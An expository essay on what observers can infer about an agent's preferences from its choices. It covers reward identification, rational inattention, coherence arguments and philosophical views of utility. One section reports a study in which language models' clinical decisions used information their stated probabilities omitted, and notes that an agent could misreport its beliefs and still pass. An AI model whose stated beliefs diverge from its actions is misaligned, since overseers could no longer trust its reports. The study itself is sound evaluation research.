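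Another worker might choose the senior post 70 percent of the time from either position. Under this assumption, a year in the senior post would be worth 0.94 more to her than a year in the junior one. Cao and colleagues give the general test and the condition for the answer to be unique up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that this condition is the same as the one for two discount factors. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because rewards that depend on the action would also fit this worker's behaviour.

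A less restrictive approach is to write the reward as a weighted sum of a few known features, such as pay and hours. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this case too, which is easier to meet with fewer features.

The problem is harder if the rewards change over time, because every step then has its own unknown values. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) looks for the explanation with the fewest changes. Its algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards for as long as one reward function can explain the behaviour. When none can, it records a change and starts again with a new reward function. This provably finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time. The paper also looks for rewards built from the fewest features when the features are unknown. This amounts to finding a matrix of low rank,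 and the paper solves an approximate version of that problem.

These methods are useful when there is independent reason to think that an agent's wants are stable or have few components. Several reward functions can still tie for the fewest changes, and if an agent's wants change often, the methods would make those wants seem more stable than they are.

### Whole careers and lotteries

An observer may also be able to offer the agent new kinds of choice, such as choices between whole courses of events. Kim and colleagues show that in an environment without chance, a maximum causal entropy agent's ordinary behaviour already reveals how it compares all courses of events with the same starting point, so offering it choices between these would add no information.

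Observing an agent's choices between courses of events reveals more about its utility function when chance affects what happens. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does. There, an agent that gains 10 extra utility in one state behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent between all states. The first agent would reveal its preference if we let it choose between a course of events that includes this state and one that avoids it.

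Such offers also reveal more about an agent that always acts optimally. For example, if the worker had to choose between switching posts every year and never moving, her choice would show whether she gains 0 or 3 from moving down, which she never does voluntarily.

The agent's choice of starting post can reveal the potentials, which choices between careers that begin in the same post never do. She would rather start in the senior post under the original rewards, and in the junior post under the shaped rewards. This assumes that being appointed to a post has no reward of its own.

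Choices involving lotteries can distinguish Asha from Ben, the two hospital managers whose different losses led to the same staffing plan at every credence. Suppose both know the night will be busy, but they can only staff for a normal night or toss a coin between quiet and busy staffing. Asha's loss is 2 from normal staffing and 1.5 on average from the coin, so she tosses it. Ben's corresponding losses are 1 and 2, so he staffs for a normal night.

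### Paying for information

The managers would also differ in how much they would give to know in advance what the night will be like. Knowing this, they would always choose the right plan and lose nothing, so the information is worth the expected loss of the best plan they could choose without it.

| Credences (quiet, normal, busy) | Value to Asha | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
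| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1.5 | 2 |

These numbers can't be compared between the managers, because each has their own units. Their ratios can. Suppose that both have the first set of credences about Monday and the second about Tuesday. A forecaster offers them either a certain answer about Monday or a one-half chance of an answer about Tuesday. Asha compares 0.5 with 0.75 and takes the chance. Ben compares 1.5 with 1 and takes the certain answer. (This assumes that each manager simply adds up the losses from the two nights.)

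The observer can vary the chance of an answer about Tuesday and note where each manager switches. Asha switches to Tuesday when the chance exceeds 1/3, and Ben when it exceeds 3/4. Each switching point determines the one ratio of costs that the manager's staffing decisions left unknown. As with Mr Smith's bets, the observer can't tell from these choices which kind of night the managers hope for.

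The same approach works for the two bakers, whose costs differed only for the first hundred loaves. Suppose each thinks demand is equally likely to be 50 or 60 loaves on one day, and 150 or 160 on another. The first baker would pay £1.25 on either day to know which it will be. The second would pay £12.50 on the first day and £1.25 on the second.

### Choosing what to notice

People also choose how much attention to pay when nobody offers them a forecast. Economists call the theory of this *rational inattention*. In the standard model, which Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, extend, information has a cost of $\lambda$ per unit and the agent buys as much as is worthwhile. If the options turn out to have values $v_j$, the agent chooses option $j$ with probability

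$$P_j(v) = \frac{P^0_j \exp(v_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k P^0_k \exp(v_k/\lambda)}.$$

This is a softmax with an extra weight $P^0_j$, which is how often the agent, before learning anything, expects to choose option $j$. The weight depends on the agent's prior credences.

Suppose a shopper initially considers brands A and B equally likely to be the better one. The shopper buys A 80 percent of the time when A is better and 40 percent of the time when B is better, so the weight on A, its overall probability of being bought, is 60 percent. When A is better, the odds of buying it are 4 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 overall, so its utility advantage over B is $\lambda\log(4/1.5) = 0.98\lambda$. The same calculation gives B an advantage of $0.81\lambda$ when B is better. An observer who treated the choices as an ordinary softmax with temperature $\lambda$ would get $1.39\lambda$ and $0.41\lambda$ instead,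 because they would mistake the shopper's overall tendency to buy A for a stronger taste for it.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the shopper had started with a credence of 0.8 that A was better, the same choices would imply advantages of $0.44\lambda$ for A and $1.35\lambda$ for B. Kristensen and Zhu prove that an observer can recover some parts of the model without knowing the prior, and more when they know it. Knowing the prior helps less with options that the agent considers too unpromising to investigate, because the agent never chooses them and its choices only put a limit on how good they could be.

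## What must be assumed about the agent before its choices say anything?

The observer could infer a ratio of 0.3 from the umbrella habit only by assuming that the walker cares about getting wet and about carrying things, and that they pick the act with the highest expected utility. Every later result also needed assumptions about what the agent cares about and how it chooses. Without them, an observer could know all of an agent's credences, see everything it does, and still learn nothing about what it wants.

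### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose a walker's credence in rain is 0.1 on Monday, 0.4 on Tuesday and 0.8 on Wednesday, and the walker takes an umbrella on Monday and Wednesday but not on Tuesday. The first two choices would make sense for someone who enjoys getting wet, and the last two for someone who hates it. Only indifference between "dry and unencumbered", "dry but encumbered" and "wet" explains all three choices.

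But we can give a utility of 1 to any course of events in which the walker does exactly what they did on those three days, and 0 to every other. Each choice then maximises expected utility, because any other choice would have guaranteed a utility of 0. The same method works for any behaviour. The calculation doesn't use the credences, so knowing them doesn't help.

A constant utility function permits any behaviour, whereas this one predicts what the agent did from Monday to Wednesday. But it does so only because the observer wrote it on Wednesday evening, after seeing that behaviour, and it doesn't predict what the agent will do on Thursday.

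The recipe fails if the observer has to describe outcomes more coarsely. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, published on a forum for AI safety research, covers a case without uncertainty where utility depends only on the final state. Suppose the worker with the junior and senior posts will retire in ten years and cares only about which post she retires from. She can have either post in any year, and she always stays where she is. If she starts in the junior post, she retires from it although she could have retired from the senior one, so the junior post must be at least as good. By the same reasoning, if she starts in the senior post, that one must be at least as good, so only a utility function that ranks them equally fits. By the theorem, a policy fits only constant utility functions exactly when conflicts like this one link all the final states.

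If she can also gain utility along the way, the result no longer holds, because we can choose a utility function that rewards her every year for not moving. So the claim that an agent maximises utility has content only once we specify what the utility may depend on.

### Who decides which outcomes are the same?

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who takes an apple when two are left in the basket, but takes nothing when only one is left. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing appears to reverse, because it is bad manners to take the last apple and deprive somebody else. In another of Sen's examples, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if they offered you a choice of tea or cocaine.

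An observer who knows the credences can tell these cases apart. The offer of cocaine changes what you believe about your host, so one utility function over evenings with various kinds of host explains both choices. The guest's beliefs about apples don't change, so the observer has to either split "having an apple" into two outcomes or conclude that the guest is inconsistent. Sen argued that choices alone can't settle this, and that any test of consistency has to refer to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or values.

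In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for when one outcome may be split into two. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences are circular unless staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. If every difference counted, nobody could ever be inconsistent, so Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This seems right about Maurice, but an observer who applies the rule must already know what it is rational to want, which is part of what they hoped to learn.

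AI researchers have had a similar argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky held that highly optimised agents will look to us like expected utility maximisers, because otherwise they would waste resources in ways they could easily avoid. The standard example is a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't imply that an agent will be *goal-directed*, which means, roughly, that it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.

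Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), mostly sides with Shah. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the traveller may simply like going round in circles. If they are states of the world at a single moment, the circular trip looks wasteful, but two problems arise. The first is that this description excludes ordinary goals. Someone might want at least one person to read their book in every year of the next thousand, and no snapshot of the world shows whether that has happened. The second is that the traveller never returns to quite the same state. They are older, perhaps sunburnt, and remember the journey. To call the trip inconsistent, we have to ignore these differences because they don't matter to people, and no theorem requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo would rather drop formal coherence and talk about goal-directedness, which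 is openly a matter of judgement. (A later note on the post expresses doubt about the two definitions but stands by the broad argument.)

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important link between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah's conclusion. The toy theorem suggests that the link might lie in long-term planning. An agent that makes long-term plans is trying to affect things far from its present actions, and a utility function over distant things can't just reward each action as it happens. This is a good reason to expect structure in the behaviour of long-term planners, but it assumes that the agent cares about distant outcomes, which the theorem doesn't show.

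An observer trying to infer a utility function has to assume a list of outcomes. The agent's choices can show that the list is too coarse, as they do on the three umbrella mornings, but never that it is too fine.

### What known beliefs make testable

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask what an observer can test without assuming anything about the values of the utility function. They let utility depend on the act and on the unknown fact that matters, such as whether a patient is ill, but not on the other details of the case. They point out that without this restriction, a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each case would fit any behaviour, and the agent wouldn't need beliefs.

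They don't require exact maximisation either. Write $p(\theta\mid x)$ for the agent's credence in $\theta$ after seeing case $x$, and $q_a$ for the probability that it chooses act $a$. They assume only that these probabilities maximise

$$\sum_a q_a \sum_\theta p(\theta\mid x)\,u(a,\theta) - C(q)$$

for some utility function $u$ and some strictly convex function $C$, which makes certain mixtures of choices more costly than others. If $C(q)$ is $\sum_a q_a \log q_a$, the agent chooses by softmax. Other functions describe agents with passing influences that the observer can't see, or agents that are reluctant to depart from a default.

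The first of two things all these agents have in common is that, once we know the agent's credence, we learn nothing more about the truth from its act. Suppose a language model gives each of 90 patients a 30 percent probability of heart disease and diagnoses it in 30 of them. If 15 of those 30 have the disease, but only 12 of the other 60 do, the model used information in its diagnoses that its stated probability left out. Checking the probability for accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because 27 of the 90 patients are ill, which is 30 percent.

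The second is that choices shift in a consistent direction as the credence rises. Write $d_a$ for the utility of act $a$ if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. As the credence $p$ in illness rises, the sum

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must never fall. The observer doesn't know the numbers $d_a$, so the test looks for any set of them, not all equal, that works. With two acts, this means that the share of patients diagnosed can rise with the credence or fall with it, but can't do both. A doctor who diagnosed fewer and fewer patients as illness became more likely would pass, as somebody who prefers to be wrong.

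Yamin and colleagues prove that these are the only tests available. (The proof needs $C$ to be convex, but not strictly convex.) If the stated credences and the choices pass both tests, some agent of roughly this kind that really holds those credences would produce the same data. Passing doesn't show that the agent being tested holds them, since a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

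They applied the tests to language models from 2025 in four clinical settings. Two settings used real records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used probability models built by a pediatrician, one for children with fever and one for crying babies who might have colic. Each setting had 200 cases. For each case, they asked the language model for a probability in one query and a decision in another, and repeated this five times. The language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

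All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test. To see how much the failures mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the mean squared error, averaged over the settings. It also shows in how many settings the second test found a clear shift in one direction.

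| Model | Error reduction from adding the decision | Settings with a clear consistent shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The reductions were largest for heart disease, averaging 16 percent, and smallest for fever, averaging 2 percent. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, the averages are uncertain enough to be consistent with no reduction. Correcting the stated probabilities for systematic over- or underestimation didn't make any combination pass. On the second test, only Llama in the fever setting clearly reversed direction. The remaining six combinations were consistent with choices that never move the wrong way, but didn't show a clear shift between every pair of neighbouring probability levels.

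Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest probabilities. Llama's answers then changed by 0.22 on average, compared with about 0.10 when it answered the same question repeatedly. The other three models' answers changed no more, or only slightly more, than when they answered the same question repeatedly.

Stated probabilities are therefore a decent but imperfect substitute for known beliefs. An observer who uses them to work out how a model weighs missed illnesses against false alarms will be at least slightly wrong about what the model believes.

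If the observer knew the agent's credences, the first test might not restrict its choices. An agent whose credence makes full and correct use of the case will pass the first test whatever it chooses, because nothing else in the case adds information about the truth. Only the second test restricts such an agent's choices. The walker who takes the umbrella at credences of 0.1 and 0.8 but not at 0.4 would fail the second test if they did so regularly.

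### When the rule of choice is unknown

A doctor who prefers to be wrong would pass the second test, and so would one who wants to be right but always picks the act they consider worst. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the agent's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

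Every reward function then fits every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Three pairs are especially simple:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero for everything,
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else,
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

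We can also start from utilities and a decision rule that seem right and reverse both without changing the choices. The umbrella walker had utilities of 10, 7 and 0 and maximised expected utility. Someone with utilities of −10, −7 and 0 who *minimises* expected utility also takes the umbrella at a credence of 0.3 or more. Similarly, in softmax, changing the sign of every utility and of the temperature leaves the odds of every choice the same.

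Preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data, as scientists normally do, can't tell us whether the walker wants to stay dry or get soaked. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs in the list is the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as possible. Reversing a reasonable pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

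These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, which seems a mild requirement.

They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the three simple ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of these people has to include details like that, as well as judgements about what counts as a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about those judgements, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier opinions.

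Some of the obvious repairs don't work. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, because the simple pairs can be made to run almost as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help, because one of the pairs has a trivial reward and another has a trivial planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but an observer could still use the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest, and so divide the complexity however they liked.

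### What knowing the beliefs removes

A planner includes both the agent's beliefs and its way of acting on them, so knowing the beliefs rules out some planners. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing the beliefs would show which of two opposite aims explains a choice. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She might want the money and believe, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his manner, that he has the better hand.

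We can use her credence that she will win to choose between these explanations. At 0.95, calling makes sense if she wants the money but not if she wants to lose. This assumes, however, that she does what she thinks will achieve her aim. If Alice wanted Bob to win but reliably chose the act she thought was worse for that aim, she would also call at 0.95. Knowing an agent's beliefs rules out every explanation that relies on different beliefs, but it can't rule out those that rely only on a different rule of choice, such as this reversed pair of aim and rule.

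*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. Either theory will do for predicting, so nobody needs to choose between them. But the choice between possible preferences matters to anyone who wants to help. Someone who thinks the walker wants to stay dry will remind them to take the umbrella, while someone who thinks the walker wants to get wet will hide it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about a helper who knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

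The best reply is that nobody is in that position. People attribute aims and mistakes to one another all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough. Even quite weak ones rule out a lot. If we assume only that an agent picks the better of two acts more often than the worse one, we rule out the reversed pair and the planner that ignores the reward. For a softmax agent, this amounts to assuming that the temperature is positive. The assumption is hard to doubt for a walker with an umbrella, but it could fail for particular decisions where a person is strongly biased.

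Another option is to treat apparent mistakes as the best an agent could do with limited time and brainpower in the environment that shaped it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be very hard to do, and that for humans it would confuse our own goals with what evolution selected for.

### A slightly wrong rule of choice

In practice, observers assume a rule for how the agent chooses and hope it is close enough to the real one. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate rule leads to a mostly accurate reward function.

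Some errors are harmless. Assuming the wrong temperature for a softmax agent, for example, changes only the units of the rewards.

Other errors directly affect the inferred utilities. Suppose an orchardist protects the trees whenever the chance of frost reaches 5 percent. An observer who assumes expected utility infers that losing the crop is 20 times as bad as paying for the protection. But if the orchardist gives a 5 percent chance the weight that an expected utility maximiser would give to 10 percent, the loss is only 10 times as bad. These choices depend only on the credence and shift in one direction, so they also pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. The observer could therefore know the orchardist's credences exactly and watch for a lifetime without noticing the error.

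Skalse and Abate prove that the usual methods for inferring a reward function from decisions over time don't tolerate any error in the discount factor. If the agent's actions can affect what happens next, and the observer assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the agent's, then for some reward functions the agent might have, the observer will infer one with a different best policy.

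For example, the worker with the original rewards and the one who loses 90 when she is promoted behave identically at their real discount factor of 0.9, so an observer who assumes 0.89 must infer the same rewards for both. But their rewards make different plans best at 0.89, so whichever plan is best under the inferred rewards will be wrong for one of them.

This is again a worst case, and further assumptions can make the error much smaller. Suppose the observer correctly assumes that the original worker's reward for moving between posts is 0, and uses that as the anchor. Her true rewards for staying are 1 in the junior post and 2 in the senior one. The observer would infer rewards of 0.92 and 2.08 by assuming a discount factor of 0.8, and 0.60 and 2.40 even by assuming 0.5. In both cases, the observer would still conclude that she prefers the senior post, but would overestimate the difference.

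People also depart from the standard rules in how they treat delay and risk. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume a constant discount factor, while behavioural research suggests that people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones. Most methods also assume that people are neutral about risk. Observers can also be wrong about which options are available, and Freedman and colleagues found that this can be catastrophic in some cases. If someone takes the stairs because they think the lift is broken, an observer who thinks they had a choice will infer that they like stairs. Knowing the person's beliefs would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about discounting or risk.

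Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested many models of human bias and found that assuming the wrong decision rule can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the assumed rule gets closer to the true one. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the rule from data instead of assuming it, estimating the rule and the rewards in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

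## Is there a fact about utility beyond what choices reveal?

Two people can carry an umbrella on exactly the same mornings, one because they want to stay dry and the other because they want to get soaked but always pick the act that is worse by their own utility function. Most people would say that these two want opposite things. But when two utility functions differ only in their units, they seem to describe people who want the same things. Economists and philosophers disagree about when utility functions that fit the same choices describe people who want different things, because they disagree about what a utility function describes.

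### Utility as a summary of choices

Economists once thought of utility as a feeling, but they had no way to measure feelings. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2004), in *How can neuroscience inform economics*, recount how revealed preference theory, which began with Samuelson, avoided the problem by equating preferences with choices. On this behavioural view, a utility function is a compact description of what someone chooses, so if two functions fit all the same choices, there is no further fact about which one is correct.

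Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a strong version of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They criticize neuroeconomics, which uses psychology and brain research to test economic theories. Their main argument, quoted in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), is that a theory of choice inspired by a brain scan adds nothing to economics unless it predicts new choices, in which case economists can test it on those choices and ignore the scan.

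Pesendorfer's *The Idea of Neuroeconomics* applies the argument to a theory by Kőszegi and Rabin, in which people compare what they get with what they expected to get. Suppose a woman can have either a mug, worth 5 to her, or some money, worth 6. She adds the value of anything she gains relative to her expectations a second time, and subtracts twice the value of anything she loses. If she expects the mug, taking it is worth 5 and taking the money is worth $6 + 6 - 10 = 2$. If she expects the money, taking it is worth 6 and taking the mug is worth $5 + 5 - 12 = -2$. In both cases, she takes what she expected.

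An economist who sees only the woman's choices learns that she might take either the mug or the money. Pesendorfer shows that this is true of the theory in general. It predicts the same choices as a list of pairwise comparisons, possibly circular, that leaves out the sense of loss and lets an agent choose any option at least as good as each of the others. Kőszegi and Rabin would reply, as Pesendorfer acknowledges, that the sense of loss is real and is what their theory is about. An observer who knew the woman's expectations could also learn more than the list contains, by waiting until she expected the mug and then surprising her with an offer of the money.

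The behavioural view is most convincing about units. There seems to be no fact about whether the walker's utilities are really 10, 7 and 0 or really 25, 19 and 5. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject the behavioural view but agree about this case. They add that the units would matter only if we wanted utility to measure satisfaction and to compare it between people. Somebody deciding which of two walkers to give their only umbrella to might want to make that comparison. Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that it is reasonable to ask how much each walker would suffer, but that the question isn't about utility as economists use the word.

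This view is harder to defend for agents who act alike until circumstances change. If her employer refused all promotions, the worker would mostly stop applying with her original rewards but carry on with the shaped ones. Suppose this never happens before she retires. If her utility function summarises only the choices she made, there was never a fact about which rewards she had, which is hard to believe.

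A behaviourist can say instead that utility summarises what the worker would choose in any situation, including those that never arise. This seems much better, and it is how economists usually talk. A demand function, for example, covers prices that no shopper will ever see. But something about the worker must make it true that she would stop applying. Her disposition presumably depends on some state she is in now, just as a vase that nobody ever drops is still fragile because of what it is made of. A behaviourist could accept this and leave psychologists to study that state. Pesendorfer says something similar about risk aversion, which may mean a fear response to a neuroscientist and a concave utility function to an economist.

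Mr Smith's wish about his wife's operation falls between these two cases. No bet reveals it, but it isn't a matter of units. A behaviourist can say that Mr Smith wants her to live if he would pay for a better surgeon. That gives the right answer but seems to get the explanation backwards, since he would pay because he wants her to live. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that even standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, and so already depends on other evidence.

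### Preferences as causes

On the mentalist view, preferences are states of mind that cause choices, so two utility functions can imply the same choices even though only one of them is true of the agent. For example, the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered.

Dietrich and List compare preferences with electrons. Physicists accept electrons, which nobody can observe directly, because their best theories need them. The best theories of decision-making all contain something that plays the role of a preference. Dietrich and List argue that economists should therefore provisionally accept that preferences exist too, unless they have separate reasons to doubt those theories. Hausman also thinks that preferences are real, but counts them among familiar everyday things, like tables and chairs.

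This is a good argument that the worker has preferences, but it doesn't help much to identify them, because both the original and the shaped rewards describe preferences she could have. Choosing between them requires more evidence, which Dietrich and List think economists should look for. They discuss a version of Sen's dinner guest, who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. The guest might be following a rule of politeness or trying to win the host's esteem. Both explanations can fit every choice at the table, but they involve different thoughts, so we would expect different answers if we asked the guest and got a truthful reply. They may also predict different choices elsewhere, such as when the guest is alone in the kitchen.

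Many mentalists think a state is a preference because of the role it plays in producing behaviour. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020) argues against this view that hypotheses about such roles reduce to hypotheses about how the agent would respond to various inputs. If so, these mentalists hardly differ from a behaviourist who considers hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. Dietrich and List are less exposed to this objection because they treat the role as a sign of a preference, which may involve more than that role. They set aside the question of what conscious feelings might add.

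### Two ways to read a representation theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem shows that an agent who satisfies their axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. A behaviourist can read the theorem as the definition of utility, while a mentalist will read it as a way of measuring something that was already there.

Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the better reading depends on the purpose, and that the mentalist reading is better for describing and explaining what people do. If "dry but encumbered" has a utility of 7 only in the sense that the walker switches at a credence of 0.3, then citing the 7 to explain why they took the umbrella today adds little to the observation that they did what they usually do.

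Okasha thinks that we need the behavioural reading of utility to give advice about what people ought to choose. If utility is just a summary of preferences, the advice to maximise its expected value means only that one's preferences should satisfy the axioms, which can be argued for separately. If utility measures how strongly a person desires something, it is much less obvious that they should maximise its average, because a cautious person might reasonably accept a lower average to avoid the worst outcomes.

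Whether there is a fact about utility beyond what choices reveal is unsettled. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want everyday psychological explanations should interpret preferences behaviourally. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can't provide the foundations of decision theory. A mentalist, who takes utility to be a real mental state, needs more than the theorem to identify an agent's utility function, because other functions combined with other decision rules would produce the same choices. For example, a walker who always picks the worse act by her own utility function chooses as a maximizer with the opposite utilities would.

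### Interpreting Karl

Interpretivists think an agent's desires are whichever ones the best overall interpretation of the agent attributes to it. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, his inner workings and how he would behave in circumstances that never arise. This person has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means by his words. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another. He isn't proposing a practical method of interpretation.

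Lewis answers that the right interpretation is the one that best satisfies a set of common-sense principles about people. The principle of rationalisation requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis spells out as maximising expected utility. The principle of charity requires us to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what we think he ought to. Lewis took this idea from Donald Davidson, who looked for an interpretation on which a person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

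Taken literally, the principle of charity would have us interpret everybody as agreeing with us, so Lewis refines it. We should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, and roughly the desires our basic values would produce if we had his beliefs. Even this is only approximate, because Karl's upbringing may have changed his basic values, for instance by teaching him to like raw eel.

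These principles let us easily reject the interpretation on which the walker wants to get soaked and always picks the worse act. It makes the person irrational every morning and gives them a desire that few people share, whereas the ordinary interpretation does neither. As we saw in the last section, simplicity can't separate the two, so we need charity to choose between them. Charity is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must share.

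Charity alone may not rule out stranger desires, such as a desire to stay dry until the third of March and get soaked from then on. Before that date, this desire explains taking an umbrella just as well as a plain desire to stay dry does. In the 1980s, Lewis began to argue that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. Being dry is more natural than being dry before a certain date or wet after it. If we prefer interpretations that give desires natural contents, we can rule out the strange desire, along with the utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else.

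Many philosophers read Lewis as holding that natural properties attract the meanings of our words, but *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* rejects this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Properties* also describes sceptics who think that calling some properties more natural than others projects human concerns onto the world. If they are right, this may not matter much when we interpret other people, because they share most of those concerns. It would matter more when we interpret an animal whose senses and needs were very different from ours.

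### When two interpretations tie

Neither charity nor naturalness clearly decides between the worker's original and shaped rewards. Many people want a better job, and many enjoy being promoted and dread demotion. It would be a little odd for her to dread losing a post she likes no better than the other one, which favours the original rewards, but people can feel this way. Lewis can also use the fact that she would stop applying if her employer refused all promotions, even if the employer never does so, because his imaginary interpreter knows such facts.

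David Lewis fixes the zero and unit of desire arbitrarily, so he doesn't count two interpretations as tied if they differ only in unit. He accepts that an agent's desires can be indeterminate when no interpretation fits well and several compromises are equally good. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refuses to believe that two really different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If somebody proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

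Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to be an agent whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing them. If two attributions predict its behaviour equally well, he thought, there may be no deeper fact about which is right. In the worker's case, his view would be close to that of the behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices.

Lewis moved further from that position in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he compares Karl with a defective mass-produced calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. In the defective one, the state has different effects, but Lewis thinks the number is still in the register, because that is what the state means in the model generally. Similarly, Karl may want to be famous because he is in the state that normally makes people seek fame, even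 though it doesn't make him seek it.

If this is right, two people could behave alike in every possible situation and still want different things, which no behaviourist can accept. Lewis admits that it seems strange for Karl's desires to depend on what the same state does in other people. He thinks it is reasonable to accept this strangeness in order to allow exceptions, as long as they are rare.

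### Evidence other than choices

Suppose the worker, on the day she retires, tells a friend that she never cared about being promoted and only liked the senior job. Gul and Pesendorfer would let her remark inspire a theory, but would not count it as evidence for or against one. Dietrich and List would count it as evidence, along with physiological data and occasionally introspection. They point out that other sciences have repeatedly found ways to observe what scientists could once only guess at. But they don't expect brain research to replace talk of preferences, because they think states of mind belong to a higher level of explanation than brain processes.

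For Lewis, her remark is more behaviour that we must make sense of when interpreting her, and she might have a reason to deceive her friend. Her past also counts, because it contains the evidence that shaped her beliefs and may have shaped her values. A behaviourist would use her past only as a record of earlier choices.

Noahpinion gives a practical reason to use evidence other than choices. Share prices move more predictably over long periods than simple theories imply, and economists disagree about whether investors' tolerance for risk changes or their expectations are irrational. In the standard formula, the price is the expected value $p = E[mx]$, where $m$ depends on investors' utility and $x$ on their beliefs about payoffs. Prices alone can't show whether $m$ or $x$ has changed. Surveys of investors' expectations might, and if the answers also helped to predict prices, the two explanations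 would no longer be equivalent.

A behaviourist could accept the surveys by counting an answer as a choice. This would preserve the view as literally stated, but it would give up most of what Gul and Pesendorfer were defending.

### Can the beliefs come first?

The assumption that an agent's credences are known exactly makes the most sense under mentalism, because if beliefs and preferences are separate states, an observer could in principle know one without knowing the other.

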